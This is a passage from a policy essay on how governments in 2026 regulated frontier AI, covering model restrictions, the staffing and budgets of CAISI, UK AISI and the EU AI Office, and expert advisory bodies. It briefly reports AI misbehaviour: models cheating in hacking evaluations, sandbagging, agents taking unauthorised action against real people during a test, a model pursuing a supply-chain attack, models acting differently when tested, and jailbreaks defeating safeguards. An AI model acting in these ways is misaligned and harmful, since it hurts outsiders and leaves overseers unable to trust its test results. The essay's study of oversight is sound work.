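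This would help to explain why the order covered Mythos at all. Amazon's technique got past Fable's safeguards, whereas Mythos already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Commerce later restored Mythos first, to a list of approved organisations, and restored Fable only after Anthropic had strengthened its classifier. That sequence suggests separate worries about who could use Mythos and what the public could do with Fable, but it does not show that any Chinese group had obtained access.

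The last explanation is the administration's feud with Anthropic, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov/FCW reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 during the resulting supply chain dispute, so the feud was already keeping the model from some of the government's own specialists. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael still ruled out working with the company again, according to Stan.

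Sacks denied that the feud had influenced the controls. No document or named witness contradicts him, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, to limit a release. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic 90 minutes and threatened criminal penalties.

Politics may have affected how officials received technical advice. Kahn cites an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had inflamed tensions because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". If they dismissed her analysis for that reason, a better analysis from her would not have helped. But the report relies on a single unnamed source, and officials could also have distrusted her because Anthropic had chosen her.

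These explanations are compatible, and several probably contributed. Officials' lack of knowledge could explain the original alarm, especially if they did not realise that weaker models could find the same flaws. It explains less of the next two weeks, when Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily and CAISI could test whatever it wanted. The end of the episode also seems to have depended partly on influence. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

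### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos. Before the launch, the company had shown officials what the models could do and told them which partners would get access. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

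Neither OpenAI nor the government has publicly given a technical reason for the delay. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in American officials' decisions to delay and then approve the release. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 again lists vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI.

OpenAI's customers fared better than Anthropic's because they did not lose a product they were already using. But Kessler's remarks at the July hearing support the view that such requests amount to de facto licensing. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

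The government also gained better access to knowledge by using its power. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to show officials important new models and their safeguards before release, assign engineers to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for their research. These commitments partly expanded existing work, since CAISI was already testing Anthropic's models. They also make the government more dependent on Anthropic's staff and computers to check Anthropic's models.

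### An unpublished framework and a new task force

The executive order gave most of the responsibility to security agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design the framework for early access to models, in consultation with Commerce. But Commerce, which houses CAISI, is not among the officials the order says the NSA's director should consult before deciding which models it covers. This makes sense for the order's narrow subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as a new means of cyberattack as well as a strategic asset, and few bodies know more about cyberattacks than the NSA. But a model that passes a hacking benchmark could still help someone make a biological weapon.

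The framework was due on 1 August. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

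Officials have good reason to keep their test questions secret, but not the rules on who must submit a model, what officials may demand and how a company can appeal. Secrecy about the rules also prevents independent specialists from pointing out mistakes in the framework. Moussouris, by contrast, could criticise the June decision because Anthropic had shown her the report.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led the Super Intelligence Force since Trump announced it on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. Michael, one of the vice chairs, trained as a lawyer and was an executive at Uber. Neither has worked as an AI researcher. It is unclear what technical staff the force itself has, but its four leaders can call on specialists in their own agencies. Clayton's position gives him access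 to specialists at the NSA, for example.

The force could inform decisions with expert knowledge better than the hurried calls of 12 June did, because its leaders have the president's backing and can ask several agencies for evidence at once. But Congress has passed no law requiring them to consult CAISI, record why they rejected its advice or publish their reasons. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the force had considered the specialists' findings.

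### Cryptography, where the NSA is the expert

In December 2026 the NSA, the most knowledgeable part of the government, made its own request. According to Digg, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

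The NSA has studied codes since it was founded in 1952 and employs many mathematicians to do so. It can judge an attack on an encryption method without asking the developer to explain it. It also knows how heavily government systems rely on a method and how long replacing it would take, which may be years. Publishing a weakness too early could help attackers during that time, but keeping it secret could leave other users unaware that they need to switch methods.

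The two companies answered on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures deal with part of the risk, but the companies announced no pause and would keep deciding what to investigate.

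Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign team can find the same weakness, a pause in America gives defenders less time to prepare. The two sides disagree about how quickly others will catch up and who should bear the risk in the meantime. Knowledge of cryptography can only partly settle that disagreement, and Goldwasser's objection does not depend on the NSA being ignorant.

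The NSA also has two tasks that can conflict. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness that threatens the public may be useful to its spies. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, which became the official American cipher in 1977. Outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a flaw in the cipher's internal tables. When academic researchers published a powerful method of attack around 1990, the tables resisted it well because IBM and the NSA had known of the method since the 1970s. But the agency had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a key in under three days. For years, outsiders could not tell where the agency's advice had strengthened the cipher and where it had weakened it.

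In June, officials with legal power shut down two models within a day, although they never published a technical case. In December the NSA, the agency with the strongest technical knowledge, only asked the companies for a pause, and they did not announce one. Its expertise gave them good reason to listen but did not oblige them to comply.

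## What expertise an AI regulator needs, and whether governments can hire it

In December 2026 the NSA could judge a threat to encryption with mathematicians it already employed. A body that regulates frontier models needs a much wider mix of people, because it has to test what a model can do, attack its safeguards, judge the developer's safety argument, inspect security, investigate incidents and make decisions that survive a challenge in court.

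### The work and the skills it requires

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) matches different checks on AI companies with the staff and access each requires. A tester with black-box access can only send a model requests and read its answers. White-box access also covers the model's weights and internal calculations, and grey-box access is in between. Black-box access is enough for a standard set of exam questions, but a test for hidden tendencies, such as deceiving people, may need white-box access. The table extends this approach to all of a regulator's work and adds rough computing needs.

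| Work | Skills | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities | Machine-learning engineers, with specialists in hacking, biology or chemistry | The model without its safeguards | High: long runs in isolated test systems |
| Testing safeguards | Researchers who attack AI models | The model as customers will use it, and details of its filters | High: many automated attempts |
| Judging a safety argument | Senior researchers and statisticians | The developer's full test records and staff | Enough to rerun some tests |
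| Inspecting security | Security engineers | Offices, data centres and access logs | Low |
| Investigating incidents | Digital forensics experts and machine-learning engineers | Records of what the model did, and the exact version involved | Enough to replay the incident |
| Deciding under law | Lawyers and experienced officials | All the evidence above | Very low |

A tester with a small budget may underrate a model, because UK AISI reports on its blog that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing changes its measured ability. Testers also have to read through the steps the model took. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along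 the way.

Testing safeguards takes people who could also work for an AI developer. A team at UK AISI writes programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. In February 2026 the institute published a technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When it advertised for more members of its Misuse Red Team, it wanted people who had done hands-on research on language models and published at leading conferences.

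A developer may present its safety argument as a safety case, like those that British offshore operators submit. In one common version, called an inability argument, the developer claims that a model could not do a certain kind of harm even if someone tried to make it. An official checking this claim has to ask whether the tests were hard enough and whether the model had enough time and tools. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and UK AISI has tried out ten methods for detecting it. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead, and the official needs to know how well they withstood attack.

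During a routine hacking evaluation run by UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, changed the security of its test systems and said that more work remained. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Even a specialist testing body can cause harm, so it needs security engineers to protect outsiders from its tests.

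### How many people a regulator needs

Stein and colleagues studied nine American inspection and audit systems and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and many outsiders could be harmed. They therefore want public bodies to run the most critical model tests, and would leave most security and management audits to private firms under public supervision.

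One paper estimated the staff required in two ways, first by comparing regulators' staff numbers with the revenue of the industries they oversee. The FAA had about 1,800 people on certification and inspection, or 29 for every $1 billion of revenue. The FDA had about 1,200 on medical devices, or between six and seven per billion. For an American AI industry with an estimated $25 billion in revenue, the FAA's ratio gave 600 to 900 people and the FDA's gave 100 to 200. The paper concluded that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditors.

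Revenue is a poor guide to how many staff an AI regulator needs, as Stein and colleagues acknowledged, and a model does not become harder to test because more customers pay for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, so applying the aviation ratio would now mean about 1,360 people for that company alone.

The other method was to estimate the work needed to review a single model. Stein and colleagues estimated that using expert knowledge of weapons to attack the model would need 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave the same estimate for each of three other jobs: testing for dangerous tendencies, studying how people use the model, and assessing its effects on society. Judging all the results would need another 3 to 20 people for a month. Their estimates for every part of the review add up to between about 54 and 456 months of one person's work per model. They called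 these figures, which date from early 2024, rough first estimates.

To see what determines how many specialists a regulator needs, suppose five developers each submit four models or major updates a year, and each specialist has ten months a year for casework. These figures are assumptions, but Stein and colleagues thought that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

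| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities | 12 people for a month on each of three dangers, per model | 72 |
| Testing safeguards | 6 people for a month per model | 12 |
| Judging safety arguments | 4 people for a month per model | 8 |
| Inspecting security | 5 people for a month, twice a year at each developer | 5 |
| Investigating incidents | A permanent team | 8 |
| Deciding under law | A permanent team | 10 |
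| Management, computing and administration | About 30% on top | 35 |
| **Total** | | **150** |

About 105 of these 150 people (70%) would be technical specialists, a share close to what Stein and colleagues found in the FDA's audit teams.

The total depends heavily on how often developers release models. If each submitted eight a year instead of four, the regulator would need another 92 testers and reviewers before adding any managers. Even at four a year, if all five developers submitted a model in the same month, the regulator would need 230 testers and reviewers but have only 92. It would then have to delay some releases, test for fewer dangers, or keep a larger staff who do research in quieter months, which would also help them keep up with the technology.

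### Three public bodies compared

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office differ greatly in what they can spend and whom they can hire. The staff figures for UK AISI come from its June 2026 advertisement for a director. Most of the figures for the EU AI Office come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and date from about September 2025, almost a year before the Office could enforce its rules on frontier models.

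| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (summer 2026) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | More than 125, with 35 more planned (September 2025) |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years (2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | €46.5 million, period not stated (2025) |
| Pay | A draft bill would allow more than the standard federal scale (June 2026) | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff (September 2026) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
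| Hiring rules | A House bill would cap the number of specially recruited experts (June 2026) | Exceptions from open competition; almost any nationality for technical jobs | EU citizens only |
| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | A new director in 2026, the third since 2023 | No head of the safety unit or lead scientific adviser (September 2025) |
| Published work | Public model assessments halted in June 2026 | Frequent test results and research | A code of practice with 27 signatories (September 2025) |

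CAISI does not appear to have published its headcount. Transformer reported in summer 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If that comparison used the British figure of about 200, CAISI had fewer than 70 people.

### CAISI's money

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by spreading the loan over two years.

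Estimates of how much better funded UK AISI is than CAISI differ mostly because only some include CAISI's loan. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which fits a CAISI budget of $15 million with the loan included. AP counts only the $10 million without the loan and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Mint's *AI oversight* gives UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, or about $89 million in autumn 2026. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so AP probably started from a slightly lower British figure. Including the loan slightly overstates CAISI's funding, because a loan normally has to be repaid.

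The gap will probably widen. The British government's 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised £120 million more in October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that to $161 million, which is 16 times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

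Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on technical experts. Transformer reports that a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million. Congress would still have to provide the authorised money each year.

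The hypothetical regulator with 150 employees would cost $37.5 million a year before any computing, assuming $250,000 per person for pay, pensions and offices. UK AISI's budget, which also covers computing and some research grants, is about $440,000 per employee. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $66 million. On either estimate, $20 million is too little, while $100 million would leave money to handle more releases or buy better computers.

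### CAISI's leaders and its move towards the White House

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anyone with recent experience of building frontier models has probably worked for one of about five companies. If a government rules out former employees of a company it dislikes, it loses a large share of the candidates.

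Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term, replaced Burns that month and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would take over as acting head. AP reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

CAISI lost much of its public role in the same months. In May the White House told it to take down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the executive order on voluntary testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more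 influence over model testing. CAISI kept testing models internally, and at least one result still became public when UK AISI published a joint assessment, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind leading American models in hacking.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

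Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought CAISI might gain influence and money. The second view has some merit, since CAISI's specialists had no formal part in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

UK AISI is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, held the same advisory role in 2023 and 2024 and led the setting up of the institute, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. The institute has continued to publish its findings, so political access need not prevent testers from reporting openly.

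### How UK AISI recruited

British departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through open competition. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, that the usual process was too slow. The people it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

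The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission approved whole classes of job in advance, provided that UK AISI stayed within agreed limits and put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. It started with a small number of posts, monitored how the institute used them and then allowed more. The government publishes the exceptions for senior posts, which makes favouritism easier to spot. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations.

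UK AISI also gets around the civil service pay scale by adding a technical allowance to the normal salary. At the highest advertised level, the allowance raises a base of £74,605 to £145,000. For technical jobs it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Other staff have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting, which usually means at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

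The institute's technical staff grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024 to about 90 people in August 2025 and over 100 in June 2026. Its total reported staff fell from about 250 in August 2025 to about 200 in June 2026, so it either cut other posts or changed how it counted.

Britain has had turnover too. Oliver Ilott, UK AISI's founding director, moved to a more senior post in the department in 2025. His successor was a former AI chief of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. De Zoete took over in 2026. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Yarin Gal, have also left their posts. UK AISI recruited well enough to continue its work through these changes.

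### What UK AISI has produced

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute gives away its evaluation software, which researchers in other countries now use. It also works with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June 2026.

Some of its research answers questions that regulators face. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open models whose weights anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The dispute over withdrawing Fable depended on a comparison of this kind.

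Its most striking result came in December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. UK AISI designed the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. It had separate systems for office work, IT management and research, along with software to detect attacks. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no route planted for the attacker to find.

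Each model began with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes suggest, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

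The models invented new techniques and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete said, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Specialists can be badly wrong about how fast models will improve, but they can discover the mistake if they have a working test.

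Computing was a small part of the cost, so a regulator running a test like this would mainly need money for staff. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. Even if only three engineers on £90,000 a year had built the network, their salaries for five months would have exceeded £110,000.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses that UK AISI disclosed in the test. The models ran without their safeguards, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. The engineers had switched off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. They had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside a small network,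 but weaker evidence that they could get into a well-defended company. UK AISI will correct the router error in the next version and test starting points both inside and outside the network.

Drawing on the findings, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, and he expected open models with similar abilities during 2027. Public versions of the two models, with safeguards, were already available, and UK AISI could not restrict them.

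### Why the EU AI Office hired slowly

The EU AI Office has far more legal power than UK AISI but found it harder to recruit. By September 2025 it had attracted some strong candidates, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. But it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

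Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission employs only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance their nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the necessary skills and that many of those who do go to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

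Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the units for AI safety and compliance alone needed at least 200 people. The whole Office was on track to have about 160. It also has well over 100 responsibilities, many of which have nothing to do with testing frontier models, so the part of its staff available for that testing was probably smaller than the imaginary regulator of 150.

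The Office may have filled the gaps since then, but its early difficulties show that ordinary personnel rules can leave a regulator short of experts even after legislators have given it wide powers.

### Pay, mission and stability

Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit model testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He is right about the pay gap. UK AISI's highest technical salary is about $195,000, while Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily receive more than $1 million a year.

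No government is likely to match that, but some leading researchers have accepted much less. UK AISI hired Irving from Google DeepMind and Leung from OpenAI. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models act as people intend. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington despite its small budget. These cases don't show how many more people would make the same choice, and a government that could find 100 of them might still struggle to find 500.

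Smaller pay differences between governments may matter more, because a specialist who has already decided to work in government can still choose which one to join. UK AISI's range for technical jobs, roughly $87,000 to $195,000, is well above the EU AI Office's $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay little tax. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. One specialist, Friederike Grosse-Holz, moved from UK AISI to the EU AI Office despite its lower pay range.

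UK AISI offers other things researchers value, including access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. CAISI can also offer access to unreleased models, but its staff have not been able to publish their assessments since June 2026. That probably hurts recruitment, because researchers build their reputations through published work.

Instability seems to have done CAISI more visible damage than low pay. Burns had accepted the salary and then lost the job for political reasons. AP reports that other staff have also left. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials invest in expertise only if they expect to keep their jobs and have some influence over policy, and CAISI's staff had reason to doubt both. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the director or ignoring the findings.

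The comparison cannot separate these causes because the three bodies differ in many ways. UK AISI pays more than the EU AI Office, hires faster, accepts foreigners and is in a city with a large AI industry. It is also a research institute, and researchers may prefer running experiments to enforcing rules. Supporters of a public agency expect legal power to attract specialists, but there is no sign of this in the EU AI Office's early experience. The separate British regulator that the Commons committee wants would be a fairer test if it were in London and offered similar pay, since it would then differ from UK AISI mainly in its work and powers.

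## Can governments borrow expertise from advisers, temporary staff and AI systems?

A public body that cannot hire enough specialists can appoint outside advisers, take on staff for a few months, or use AI systems for part of the work. All of these cost less than a large permanent staff, but the help may come too late or from people with a stake in the decision, and officials may ignore it.

### The office that advised Congress

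Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to warn it early about the effects of new technologies. Congressional committees requested the studies, and the office released each report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* A committee therefore could not withhold findings it disliked. Outside experts reviewed each full assessment, which set out several policy options.

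In its last year the office had about 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Technology Assessment* (2007). The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during wider cuts to government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), critics thought its reports took too long and that some were biased. Their central complaint was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Senator Connie Mack argued that bodies such as the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, could collect the same information. But the Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted the GAO's head as saying that taking on the work during budget cuts was "not too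 feasible".

He was right about the next few years. The GAO did not begin technology assessments until seven years after OTA closed, and had completed 16 by 2019, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA had produced 750 documents. Many were shorter papers, so the totals are not directly comparable, but Congress clearly lost a lot of advice. In 2019 the GAO opened a larger science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

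A full OTA assessment often took more than a year. That is too slow for a decision about one AI model, but such an assessment could help Congress decide what kind of regulator to create.

### Europe's scientific panel

The EU AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Up to a fifth of them may come from outside the EU and its closest partner countries. The panel can therefore include Americans such as Miles Brundage, whom the Office could not employ because it hires only EU citizens.

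The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must approve the alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start when it receives them.

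An alert can also lead the Commission to apply the AI Act's strictest duties to a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. This is useful when a model is dangerous but was trained with less computation than the Act's threshold.

The majority rule protects developers from one expert's false alarm. But if only three members understand a biological danger, they have to persuade 28 others, most of whom work in different fields. The expert leading a task needs the support of 20 members to get a developer's confidential records, and the Office can still refuse. The Commission pays experts only for tasks the Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid. The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert.

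Panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applying this rule takes some judgement. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Hobbhahn serves in a personal capacity, but the Commission still has to decide when such a tie should keep an expert off a particular task.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. This is weak evidence of the panel's value either way, because the panel was only five months old and its members may not have found a danger that justified an alert.

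### Advisory reports and the people who write them

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI for the International AI Safety Report (2026). A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised them. A government with no testers of its own can use the report to learn what specialists broadly agree on. For example, the report found that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, which officials ought to know when they read a developer's test results.

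However, a yearly report can't settle an argument about a particular model. The 2026 edition came out in February, four months before Anthropic released Fable 5. Officials also still face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", summarised in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026). If governments act early, they may lock in poor rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm. Scientists can estimate the risks of each course, but choosing between them is a political decision.

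American presidents have an advisory council on science and technology. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force decided to commission a report from the council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the 13 members appointed in March, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. David Sacks is a co-chair.

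AIP found that only one of the 13 members, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. It called this a striking departure from earlier councils, though the White House planned to appoint more members. The council's business leaders know the industry well, but several could lose money if their report led to strict rules. None of the 13 runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so the council might judge those companies more harshly than its members' own companies.

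The EU had a similar problem with an earlier expert group on AI ethics. Von Knebel reports that only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and that the group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Industry representatives had wanted a more positive vision.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA offers the best evidence on whether officials follow expert advice, because its advisory committees hold non-binding votes on drugs and the agency then publishes its decision. The FDA can add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting to a committee's permanent ones, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). An AI regulator could similarly add a virologist just for meetings about a model's biological abilities.

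*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 88% of the 298 cases where the two could be compared.

Some matches would happen by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favour most new drugs. In the 207 cases about new drugs, the committees voted for 71% and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The actual figure for new drugs was also 88%, so the votes and decisions are related, but this doesn't prove that the advice changed the decisions. The FDA's own reviewers study the same data and may reach the same conclusion without the committees' advice. Daval and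 colleagues note that the agency could also set up a meeting to favour the result it wants.

The FDA follows its advisory committees' positive votes more closely than their negative ones. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Many of the 20 approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been better evidence, but the agency seldom asked the committee to review it. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, despite a nearly unanimous vote against it.

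The FDA also departs from advice more often when a committee is divided, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). This is reasonable for an agency with its own specialists, because when outside experts disagree, someone still has to decide which side has the better argument.

An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FDA held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* suggests that the agency avoids calling its advisers back before a controversial reversal, to protect its reputation. Daval and colleagues also consider innocent explanations for the decline, such as the cost of meetings and the pandemic. Advisers who can raise concerns themselves, as the EU panel can, are harder to avoid.

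### Secondments and fixed terms

Advisers mostly judge evidence that other people have gathered, whereas temporary staff can run tests and question developers themselves. In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a fixed period and then goes back. Britain brings private-sector specialists into its departments this way, and Singapore also sends civil servants to work in companies. Canada wants to place 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service, according to von Knebel. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the US Tech Force, an American government programme that offers two-year posts.

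Temporary staff leave soon after they have learned the job. Bank examiners at the FDIC needed at least six months to get to know a large bank. If an AI developer takes as long to understand, a tester on a two-year contract has about 18 months of fully useful work. Unless permanent colleagues record what the tester learned, the next tester has to start again. Von Knebel warns that an agency that borrows expertise without building its own can become more dependent on industry over time.

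New recruits can also be the first to lose their jobs. Brookings found that at least a quarter of the federal government's AI job advertisements since 2016 appeared in 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were therefore probably still on probation, with little job protection, when the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025, though nobody knows how many left.

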